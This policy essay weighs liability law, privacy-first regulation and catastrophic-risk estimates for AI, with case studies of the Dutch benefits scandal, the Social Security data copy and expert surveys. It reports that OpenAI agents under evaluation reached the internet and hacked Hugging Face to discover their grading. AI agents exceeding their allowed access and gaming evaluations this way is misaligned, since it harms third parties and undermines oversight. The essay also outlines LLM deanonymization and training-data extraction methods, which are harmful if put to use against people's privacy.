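If governments don't require prior approval, they need another way to make companies careful. One is liability law, which makes companies pay for harm after they cause it. Officials don't have to predict the harm, and companies, which know their products best, can choose their own precautions.

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 million dollars a year and cuts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar accident from 1% to 0.5%. It prevents an average of 5 million dollars of harm a year, so it is worth having. Whether a company buys it depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for.

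| The company | Payment after an accident | Average yearly saving from the safeguard | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| can pay in full | $1 billion | $5 million | yes |
| has only $100 million | $100 million | $0.5 million | no |
| can pay, but victims prove their case one time in ten | $1 billion or nothing | $0.5 million | no |
| has only $100 million, but the law requires full insurance | $1 billion, from the insurer | $5 million in lower premiums | yes |

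If insurers can estimate the odds, compulsory insurance solves the problem of small companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. It doesn't work for the largest disasters, because no company or insurer could pay for an attack that did 130 trillion dollars of harm. Even a very rich developer would therefore have too little reason to prevent one.

Narayanan and Kapoor think liability suits AI better than rules that depend on predicting risks, but they mention two drawbacks. Courts may be unable to establish what caused a harm, and fear of lawsuits may discourage useful products.

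The first drawback helps explain why companies have been more careful with self-driving cars than with social media. When a driverless car hits someone, it is clear whose car it was. Uber, which had a lax safety record, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after losing its licence. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. The example of self-driving cars only partly supports the case for relying on liability, though, since Cruise could not have lost its licence if the law had not required one.

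### Privacy after the fact

Putting innovation first would mean protecting privacy mainly through penalties for misuse and existing laws for particular sectors. Rules on medical records, bank secrecy and credit reports still apply when an organisation uses AI. A woman whose benefits stopped because software confused her with someone of the same name could appeal as she would if a clerk had made the mistake.

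Penalties work less well for leaks. If a breach costs 50 million people $200 each and one victim in a hundred wins compensation, the company pays $100 million for $10 billion of harm. A regulator can fine the company for the difference, but only if it discovers the breach and has the power to impose a fine that large. Laws written for specific sectors also have gaps. American medical privacy law, for example, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not a chatbot that someone tells about their symptoms.

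Some developers might want a model to read a user's search history to judge whether a request is malicious. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose this because it gives thieves another way to reach the data. They also think that if AI is a normal technology, mass surveillance, discrimination and inequality matter much more than catastrophes. An article in the law review Jotwell notes that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A government could therefore accept their view of catastrophic risk and still adopt strict privacy laws.

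### Harm that nobody can repair

Both positions depend to some extent on people learning from harm after it appears, which societies often do. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new mechanisms to halt trading when prices fall too fast. But learning this way works only if small failures come before large ones, and when losses have a fat tail, the first serious failure may be the worst.

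Fines and compensation cannot undo a deadly epidemic or the theft of fingerprint data. *Catalyzing Crisis* (CNAS, 2025) calls on policymakers to take precautions against AI's worst outcomes.

Thierer's rule has an exception for concrete, near-term threats, and it may cover more than his allies would like. Thefts of personal data are common, so the danger to a national fingerprint database is concrete, and a government could limit what the database holds without abandoning his principle. The exception is less helpful for a new kind of catastrophe, because there might be no convincing evidence of the threat until the catastrophe happens.

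Narayanan and Kapoor have a better reply, because much of what they call resilience has to happen before the harm. A hospital must fix its software before an attack, and a DNA supplier must screen orders before someone builds a virus. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they ask for stronger reasons when a measure restricts people who have done nothing wrong, bypasses the normal legislative process, or replaces a less restrictive alternative. They add that estimates of the chance of extinction are too unreliable to justify such measures.

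Narayanan and Kapoor may still undervalue a short delay. If restricting a model keeps it from attackers for four months, and hospitals need three months to fix the flaws it can find, the restriction could prevent most of the damage. They partly concede this, since they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. That extra time would not help against a danger for which nobody has a defence.

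### Can institutions keep up?

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but not their account of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asks whether AI is normal at all. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he argues that models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary measures by governments.

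Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have done little to build resilience. Building it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the American federal government handles badly. This is a problem for their theory, because if institutions take decades to adopt a new technology, they may also take decades to adopt defences against it, and attackers can move faster.

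Advocates of innovation first reply that restrictions have a worse weakness. A government that relies on keeping AI scarce could lose its protection all at once if someone discovered a cheaper way to train models, while hospitals that had improved their defenses would still have them. That is a good reason to start building resilience now, but it doesn't show that resilience will be ready in time.

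### The 2025 expectations in 2026

The economic expectations have held up best. By May 2026, American growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) called generative AI adoption "boring even".

The prediction about forecasting is in more doubt. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is chance. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, after the professionals had led comfortably in early 2025. The tie is consistent with people already being close to the limit of accuracy, but also with AI systems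 being on their way to overtaking them.

Kapoor and Narayanan have become more impressed by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In 2025 they stressed that agents were too unreliable for many real tasks. By May 2026, writing with colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they saw mounting evidence that agents could work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. Agents that can do this may still be unreliable in everyday work. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint statement with forecasters who expect superintelligence soon, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) predicted that AI would keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029. Both sides also wanted independent audits and opposed letting AI control critical systems on its own.

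Events have most weakened the claim that risks arise from deployment and not development. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so the harm to an outside company occurred during development. The incident fits the advice to limit what a system can reach, but it means that governments have to pay attention to laboratories as well as to hospitals and banks.

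Narayanan and Kapoor have also given more prominence to the possibility that AI will begin to improve itself. In their 2025 guide, they maintained that their main argument would still hold if this happened, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they would be more likely to be wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself. He takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

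## The case for putting privacy and other present harms first

Supporters of the last of the five views argue that a public body's first duty is to identifiable people who have already been harmed, especially by the state itself. If a software error stops a woman's benefits, officials can pay her what she missed and correct the software this month, without needing a forecast.

Much of the argument's force comes from cases where the state itself causes the harm. Most people think it is worse to injure someone than to fail to protect them from somebody else. A tax office that wrongly takes money from families therefore has a stronger duty to stop doing so than to protect those families from hackers. This reason doesn't apply when a company or a criminal causes the harm, so supporters then have to rely on the strength of the evidence.

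Many of those who would put present harms first are privacy lawyers or researchers in AI ethics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, known for an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, such as companies taking people's data to build products. They wanted attention on the "very real and very present exploitative practices" of AI companies, not on imaginary digital minds.

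Some critics add that talk of catastrophe benefits those companies. A developer that warns its product might end civilisation is also advertising how powerful the product is. It can call for rules on future systems while still collecting personal data, and it can support licences that smaller rivals can't afford.

An AI company might have reason to exaggerate a danger, but that doesn't show that the danger is small. A vaccine maker profits from warning of an epidemic even when the epidemic is really coming. AI companies also don't always welcome rules meant to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a Californian bill of that kind in 2024. Whether concern about disasters draws effort away from present harms is a separate question.

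### Seven kinds of privacy harm

Two American law professors, Citron and Solove (2022), in *Privacy Harms*, divide these injuries into seven types. The examples here are illustrations.

| Type of harm | Example |
|---|---|
| Physical | A stalker finds a woman's new address and attacks her |
| Economic | A thief borrows money in someone else's name |
| Reputational | A background check wrongly shows a job applicant as a criminal |
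| Psychological | A patient lives in fear that neighbours will learn of a leaked diagnosis |
| Autonomy | People stop criticising the government because officials may be reading their messages |
| Discrimination | An employer dismisses someone after learning of a disability |
| Relationship | A patient stops confiding in a doctor who has shared her records |

*Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), a study of incidents that people reported from their own lives, added the loss of psychological safety to the list. Calo, in *Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, prefers a narrower definition that ties privacy harm to losing control of personal information. He thinks this limit helps people see when another value, such as equality, is more directly at stake. If software accuses a woman of fraud because of her nationality, Citron and Solove can count this as a privacy harm, while Calo might see mainly an injury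 to equality. She needs a remedy under either definition, but a privacy office and an equality office may each expect the other to provide it.

### Why courts and economists undercount them

People who sue in American federal courts must show that they have suffered a concrete harm. The credit agency TransUnion wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for the false label, though the other 6,332 had the same label in their files. Citron and Solove object that judges can now override Congress's decision about which harms count.

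Judges also have a practical reason for caution. On his blog, TeachPrivacy, Solove points out that one case can involve the data of tens of millions of people, so awarding each person even small damages could bankrupt a company without helping anyone much. He also says that class actions often enrich lawyers but fail to deter violations.

Officials who analyse costs and benefits can make a similar mistake by counting only proven fraud. Suppose thieves copy the records of 10 million people. They defraud 2% of them of 500 dollars each, and each of the others spends an hour checking bank statements and changing passwords. The fraud comes to 100 million dollars, and the lost time, at 20 dollars an hour, adds another 196 million. An analyst who leaves out the lost time misses about two-thirds of the cost, even before putting a value on fear. Some of the fraud may also come years later, when nobody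 can prove which leak made it possible.

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis can reply that analysts should count the lost hours and ask people what they would pay to avoid the worry, as they already do for small risks of death. That would make the total more accurate. An analyst using the seven types could also overcount harm, for example by recording one anxious week as both distress and lost autonomy.

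### What AI adds

People reveal a lot about themselves without meaning to. Someone who writes under a false name about night shifts, a local bus route and her child's insulin pump has told readers roughly where she lives, what work she does and that her child has diabetes. An investigator could always have put such clues together, but this took hours and was rarely worth doing.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI has lowered that cost. The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised what each person had posted, and the researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web.

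The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

In a second test, they matched Hacker News accounts against a fixed set of LinkedIn profiles. The system worked in four steps:

1. A model extracts clues such as a person's job, interests and writing style.
2. A search turns the clues into numbers and finds the profiles that are most similar.
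3. A model compares the best candidates in detail and picks one.
4. The system estimates its confidence and gives no answer if the confidence is too low.

When Lermen and colleagues set the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it identified 45.1% of the users. An older method that didn't use language models identified 0.1%.

These people were easier to find than most, because they had published their real names and had little reason to hide. Lermen and colleagues warn that their success rates may overstate how well the system would work on ordinary anonymous accounts. On the harder task of linking the same person's accounts across different film forums on Reddit, the system found only 2.8% at the same accuracy. The agent did have some success with people whose identities someone had tried to conceal. It tried to identify 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews and named 11,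 and the researchers judged nine of those names to be correct.

Even a much lower success rate would matter to a government that wanted to find its critics. It could investigate 100,000 anonymous accounts for $100,000 to $400,000. If the agent did a tenth as well as on Hacker News, it would correctly identify about 6,700 people. If it made mistakes as often as it did there, it would also wrongly name about 7,400 people as account owners.

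AI models can also leak their training data. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually produced other text, and for about 200 dollars they recovered more than 10,000 passages from its training data, some containing personal details. Public bodies that train models on citizens' files take on a similar risk. The *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) from Ireland's national cyber security centre, NCSC-IE, lists the exposure of training data among the dangers to public bodies. Few of the organisations it surveyed had monitoring designed for AI.

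### Impact assessments before a system goes live

Putting present harms first does not have to mean waiting for victims. Privacy law already requires officials to look for harm in advance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The process has four stages:

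1. **Check the trigger.** An assessment is always necessary for large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records, for large-scale monitoring of public places, and for extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects.
2. **Justify the system.** Officials describe what they will do with the data, and explain why they need it and why the intrusion is proportionate.
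3. **Reduce the risk.** They consider how likely and how severe the harm to people would be, and choose safeguards. Where appropriate, they ask the people affected for their views.
4. **Consult the regulator.** If the risk would still be high, they must ask the data protection authority before they start. It normally has eight weeks to give written advice, and it can forbid the project.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the separate national lists of projects that need an assessment with a single EU list and a common template. Lawmakers have already postponed some of the AI Act's rules until December 2027, including the requirement that public bodies assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights.

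The American privacy impact assessment, which Congress introduced in the E-Government Act of 2002, is required even when the risk is not high. A federal agency must carry one out before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable information about the public. Officials record what information they will collect and why, who they will share it with, what choice people have, and how they will keep it secure. The agency's chief information officer or an equivalent official reviews the document, and the agency publishes it where practicable. In 2025, the White House separately gave agencies until April 2026 to put safeguards such as impact assessments in place for "high-impact" AI.

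The American procedure is weaker at the final stage, because no independent regulator has to approve a risky project. It is also hard to enforce in court. In 2017 a privacy group sued to stop a presidential commission from collecting voter data without a privacy assessment. A federal appeals court rejected the request because the group was not a voter and had not suffered the kind of injury Congress wanted to prevent.

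### Grading by impact and not by likelihood

American agencies also follow a security standard called FIPS 199, which the government's standards institute issued in 2004. Officials separately grade the damage that would result if someone exposed a system's information, altered it, or made it unavailable. The grade is low if the damage would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if "severe or catastrophic". Under a companion standard, the highest of the three grades determines how strong the system's basic protections must be.

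Officials assign the grade without considering how likely an attack is. A database that nobody has ever attacked gets the same grade as one that criminals attack every day, if a successful attack would do equal damage. Officials consider likelihood later, when they adjust the protections. This approach is close to the weak form of the precautionary principle. American agencies have used the approach for two decades without halting their work, probably because a high grade leads to stronger protections rather than a ban.

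The standard has a weakness on privacy because its examples of catastrophic harm to individuals involve death or life-threatening injury. A leak that ruined a million people's credit might get only a moderate grade for harm to individuals, although an agency could still give it the top grade for major financial loss.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities introduced a model to find incorrect applications for childcare benefit. It gave each claimant a risk score from 0 to 1, and the staff handling the files could not see the reasons for a score (Eychenne, *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*). Amnesty International found that the model included a category for "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and gave people of other nationalities higher scores (DutchNews, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

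In 2014, Leigh-Anne Jansen and her husband had to prove that they had spent their benefit on childcare. They sent in the details, and the office asked for more documents without telling them which. It then stopped the payments and demanded 7,000 euros, then 9,000, then 5,000. The journalist Heikkila describes another mother, whose ordeal lasted nine years and drove her into depression. The Jansens' case closely fits Solove's long-held argument that Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man never learns what he is accused of, describes the danger of government databases better than Orwell's Big Brother does.

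The tax office's repayment policy also contributed to the harm. If parents could not account for a small part of their costs, the office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, and the courts allowed this for years. A fairer model would have spared many families an investigation, but those it selected would still have faced a ruinous penalty for a small mistake.

The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. More than 69,000 people applied for compensation, and officials had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a government letter to the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Each recognised victim receives at least 30,000 euros. The government told the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that the average was about 40,400 euros and that it had paid over 1.7 billion euros by the end of 2025, which implies about 42,000 victims. The budget for the whole recovery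 operation is 11.3 billion euros, more than the 10 billion dollars that Shulman and Thornley would spend on AI safety over a decade.

By comparison, the Dutch privacy regulator fined the tax authorities 2.75 million euros in 2021 for their use of nationality data. A fine that small could hardly have deterred them, and taxpayers pay both the fine and the compensation. The cabinet hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027, 14 years after the model was introduced. In a letter in the official gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen, it accepts that no sum can fully make up for what happened to some parents and children.

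The GDPR did not apply until 2018, so the tax authorities did not have to carry out the impact assessment it requires when they built the model. Today they would clearly have to, because the model profiled people automatically and affected their income. Someone would have to explain in writing why the model needed data on a parent's nationality. But the officials who want a system usually write its assessment, and they may accept a poor explanation unless the regulator reads it.

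### The copy of America's Social Security records

An American case from 2025 shows what can happen when senior officials overrule such a document. The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps a master file called Numident, which holds the name, birth details, citizenship, parents' names and other information of everyone who has applied for a Social Security number. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose staff sought access to data across the government. A judge restricted their access to the SSA's records in March, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction on 6 June.

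This account of what followed comes mainly from the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025). Borges was the SSA's chief data officer. On 10 June, he says, a former DOGE employee asked for a separate cloud system to which staff could transfer Numident. On a risk form, career security officials gave the plan a score of 15, or "very high". They wrote that unauthorised access would have a "catastrophic impact" on beneficiaries and the agency's programmes. They recommended using no real data, letting the agency's infrastructure division enforce its security policy, and getting the normal security authorisation first.

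On 25 June another official with links to DOGE approved the transfer. On 15 July the chief information officer, Aram Moghaddassi, who had also worked for DOGE, gave the system provisional authorisation. He wrote that the business need outweighed the security risk and added, "I accept all risks". Borges's lawyers reply that the American people bear those risks. As far as Borges knew, nobody had adopted any of the three safeguards.

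The Social Security Administration (SSA) disputes that the data was in danger. It told NPR that the system was walled off from the internet, that career officials oversaw it and that the agency knew of no compromise, according to Michigan Public's *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025). Borges, the whistleblower, resigned three days after his complaint.

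More has come out since, though much of it concerns other conduct. In January 2026 the government admitted in court that DOGE staff had used an unapproved outside server to share data in March 2025, and that one of them had sent a locked file, apparently with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, outside the agency. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) notes that the SSA could not establish what the staff had shared. In March 2026 a second whistleblower alleged that a former DOGE engineer had claimed to have Numident and another restricted database, at least one of them on a thumb drive (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The agency disputes this allegation too.

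A third complaint, in June, concerned the state's own misuse of records. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push* that a former senior official alleged the administration had discussed recording millions of living people as dead to pressure immigrants to leave. People the government lists as dead can lose access to benefits and bank accounts.

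Outside scrutiny has been slow. FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two senators complained that the SSA still could not say with certainty what data had left the agency in the incidents it had admitted. Congress's auditors looked at six other agencies in GAO's *DOGE* (2026). Four said that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems between them, but gave the auditors too little information to determine how far the access went, and two did not say which systems were involved. American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* explains that the watchdog group sued in November for SSA records that might show who had the data and whether it was still at risk. None of these disclosures shows that an outsider has stolen the cloud copy.

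### A privacy failure can be rare and enormous

Theft of the Numident copy could be a rare and large privacy harm, though governments often treat privacy harm as frequent and small, and catastrophe as rare and large. Suppose there was a 1% chance that thieves would steal the copy, and a theft would cost 300 million people $200 each. The total loss would be $60 billion, and the expected loss $600 million. If the average loss were $334, the total would pass $100 billion, one of the thresholds for catastrophe in the 2026 expert survey. The government might also have to issue everyone a new Social Security number, an outcome Borges discussed with his superiors.

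Such thefts do happen on a smaller scale. In 2025 hackers attacked Morocco's social security fund and leaked the personal and financial details of nearly 2 million people, according to POST, the British parliament's science office.

Break-even analysis works here much as it does for an epidemic. If preparing artificial records for the developers had cost 6 million dollars, it would have paid for itself by lowering the chance of a 60-billion-dollar theft by 1 in 10,000. The career officials could give good advice without knowing the exact odds, but they had to take seriously a harm that nobody had yet suffered, which is difficult for anyone who would act only on documented injuries.

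### Rights as limits

Many people who put present harms first would object to assigning a value to privacy at all. They think people have rights that a government may not violate merely to increase total benefits. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps" over such calculations.

Suppose that each year, fraud software saves a tax office 50 million euros but wrongly ruins 1,000 families, who lose 40,000 euros each. The families lose 40 million in total, so on expected value the office should keep the software, for a net gain of 10 million a year. Someone who believes in rights can object that it is wrong to ruin innocent people to save other taxpayers a few euros each. Compensation would not fully answer the objection, because the office would still be accusing people it had no good reason to suspect.

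Privacy and data protection are fundamental rights in the EU, and a government that limits them must show that the limit is necessary and proportionate and leaves the core of the right intact. A health ministry could not read everyone's private messages just to slightly lower the chance of an epidemic, but it might be able to test wastewater for new viruses, because that reveals little about any one person.

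Rights are less helpful for dividing a budget. They require the tax office to stop using the software, but they don't determine whether the next million euros should go to data security or vaccine research. A government could treat rights as limits on what it may do and choose among the permitted policies by expected value.

People also have a right to life, which can require a government to act before anyone has died. In 1991 an expert report warned that methane might explode at a rubbish tip in Istanbul, where people had built homes nearby. The authorities did too little, and in 1993 an explosion killed 39 people. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2004 that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew or should have known of the danger. Under a rule of acting only on documented harm, they would have had no duty to act before the explosion.

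It also seems unfair to ignore people only because nobody can name them yet. The 39 victims were as real as the Dutch parents, though no official could have said before the explosion which residents would be among them. Supporters can still put certain harms ahead of speculative ones, but that argument depends on the quality of the evidence, and evidence of danger can exist before there is a victim. Lermen and colleagues showed that AI can identify people who post anonymously, and they did so without exposing any anonymous Hacker News user. An official who accepts that experiment as grounds for protecting privacy should also be willing to consider tests showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen, even if nobody has yet used a model to make one.

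## Can the likelihood of an AI catastrophe be estimated?

All five views depend to some extent on how much anyone can know about the odds of a catastrophe. Cost-benefit analysts need at least a rough probability, while the argument for maximin is strongest when nobody has one. Officials also have to decide whether a published figure, such as a one-in-five chance by 2030, is good enough to use in a budget.

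### Does every decision imply a probability?

Keynes thought that a European war had no calculable probability, but that some other events did. A roulette player knows the odds, and a life insurer can work them out from records of past deaths. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King defend a similar distinction in *Radical Uncertainty* (2020). They argue that people who put a number on a unique event are often just disguising their ignorance. Before the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in 2011, President Obama's advisers gave him odds from about 40% to 95% that bin Laden was inside. Obama said it was fifty-fifty. Kay and King think he meant that he didn't know and had to decide anyway, not that he had calculated a probability of 0.5.

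Milton Friedman rejected the distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that economists can treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability. A betting argument known as the Dutch book supports him. Suppose an official will pay £30 for a ticket that pays £100 if an AI catastrophe happens by 2031, and £80 for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker can sell her both for £110. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so she loses £10 whatever happens. If she is willing to buy or sell at her own prices, she can rule out a certain loss only by making them add up to £100. Prices of £30 and £70, for example, would then behave like probabilities of 30% and 70%.

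But she doesn't have to trade at every price. She might buy the first ticket only below £5 and sell it only above £40. Nobody could then guarantee a profit at her expense, and no single number would describe her belief. Avoiding a Dutch book also doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate, since a person who says 1% and a person who says 60% can both avoid one.

People's actual choices are also a problem for Friedman's view. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if they thought there were fewer than 30 black balls. Yet most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if they thought there were more than 30. No single probability of drawing black fits both choices. Friedman's supporters can call these choices a mistake, but many people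 stand by them even after hearing the problem explained.

A ministry can't abstain the way a gambler can decline a bet, because refusing to pay for a safeguard is also a decision. Still, one decision shows only a limit on how likely officials think an attack is. If a ministry spends £20 million on a measure that would save £1 billion in an attack, it is acting as if the chance of the attack is at least 2%, but its officials might believe the chance is 3% or 30%.

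An official can therefore doubt that there is one right probability and still care about consistency. If another department refuses to spend £5 million on a different measure that would also save £1 billion in the same attack, it is acting as if the chance of the attack is below 0.5%. If the government replaced the first measure with this one, it would have the same protection for £15 million less, however likely the attack is. Such contradictions are easier to find when departments write down a range of probabilities and their reasons for it, though the range may still be wrong.

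### What 272 experts believed in late 2025

The largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks is the survey by Saeri and colleagues. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only those on which they claimed expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. MIT FutureTech explains that the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. A harm counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level on any of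 ten scales, such as at least one million deaths or at least 100 billion dollars in financial losses.

The experts answered for two situations. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
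|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI with goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| Loss of privacy | above 5% | 5–10% |

The top two categories overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" also includes accidents and systems that act against their users' wishes. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong in either.

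With mitigations, the experts' estimate of the likelihood of a privacy catastrophe is between 5% and 10%, because none of the 24 risks fell below 5% and privacy was not among the five that stayed above 10%. They therefore thought it less likely than a catastrophic cyberattack, but not by a huge margin. Even under business as usual, they did not put privacy among the five risks with the highest expected severity.

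That figure is surprisingly high for privacy, since the privacy scale defines a catastrophe as a total surveillance state or a global loss of privacy. A theft of 300 million Americans' Social Security records would count only as "severe". If the theft cost the victims $60 billion, it would fall into a gap in the financial scale, where "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion.

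The privacy figure is also a poor guide to ordinary leaks, which are the main problem a privacy regulator has to deal with. One expert in the survey called catastrophic privacy failures possible but rare, since someone would have to link data from several sectors and exploit it for a long time. The same expert expected large leaks to stay common even with good safeguards, because AI use keeps growing.

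### Average beliefs and real frequencies

Saeri and colleagues warn that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 100 of the 1,000 days for which she predicted a 10% chance. Nobody can run this check on experts who have each given a few answers about disasters that have never happened. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the true chance could be well outside it.

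An average can also hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts estimate the risk at 2% and one estimates it at 82%, the average is 10%, though none of them believes that figure. The survey's participants disagreed most about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

Combining the separate figures into one would also be a mistake, and the researchers say nobody should do it, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, the chance would be only 10%.

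The word "catastrophe" may mislead officials most. The survey asked about harm over five years, and some participants seem to have added up many small losses. One divided the threshold of 100 billion dollars across the five years, treated 20 billion a year as catastrophic, and pointed out that scams in Australia alone already cost about 10 billion a year. On that reading, false information could cause a "catastrophe" without anything that an emergency planner would recognise as an emergency. The researchers had raised the threshold from 10 billion dollars after a pilot because some AI-related damage already exceeded that.

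The choice of participants probably pushed the numbers up, because people who worry about AI risk are more likely to study it and to answer a survey about it. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others put themselves forward on a public form. Among those who named their employer, about 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies. Nearly four-fifths of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and the researchers did not choose them for a record of accurate forecasts.

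On the other hand, the experts answered before some alarming events, including the news that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. That news came a week before Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered the survey. Nobody knows how much it would have changed the experts' answers.

Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, said that nuclear power or aviation risks "at that level would be treated as intolerable". The comparison fairly reflects how worried the experts are. But engineers can estimate the risk of a dam or an aircraft partly from decades of failures and component tests, and the survey has no similar evidence to draw on. A regulator could reasonably use the results to decide which risks to investigate first, but should be more reluctant to use the 21% figure in a cost-benefit analysis.

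### Forecasting tournaments

People with a record of accurate predictions have given much lower figures, though for a much worse event. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier contests. The typical superforecaster put the chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.01%, and the typical AI expert put it at 0.35%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, the figures were about 0.4% and 3%.

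These numbers may conflict with the 2026 survey less than they seem to. Suppose disasters become ten times rarer each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, a simple kind of fat tail. If the chance of more than a million deaths is 21%, the chance of more than 800 million is then about 0.026% (21% divided by 800), which is between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The assumption could easily be wrong, and many of the survey's catastrophes would involve lost money or lost rights instead of deaths. The example shows only that officials need to check how each forecast defines a catastrophe before comparing them.

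Superforecasters have no track record of predicting disasters of this size either, and they have underestimated AI progress. When the institute later checked the tournament's short-term questions, it found that superforecasters had given AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts about 9%. AI systems won gold in July 2025. The institute also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so an official can't simply adopt the estimates of the most accurate forecasters.

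In a later project, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They report in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025) that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. After weeks of reading and argument, neither group had changed its views much.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan consider three ways to estimate the probability of extinction by AI and conclude that policy should not use the resulting numbers. The first is to count similar cases in the past, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts using physical laws and observations, but nobody has a comparable theory of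 how AI would cause extinction. The third is personal judgment, which they regard as little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

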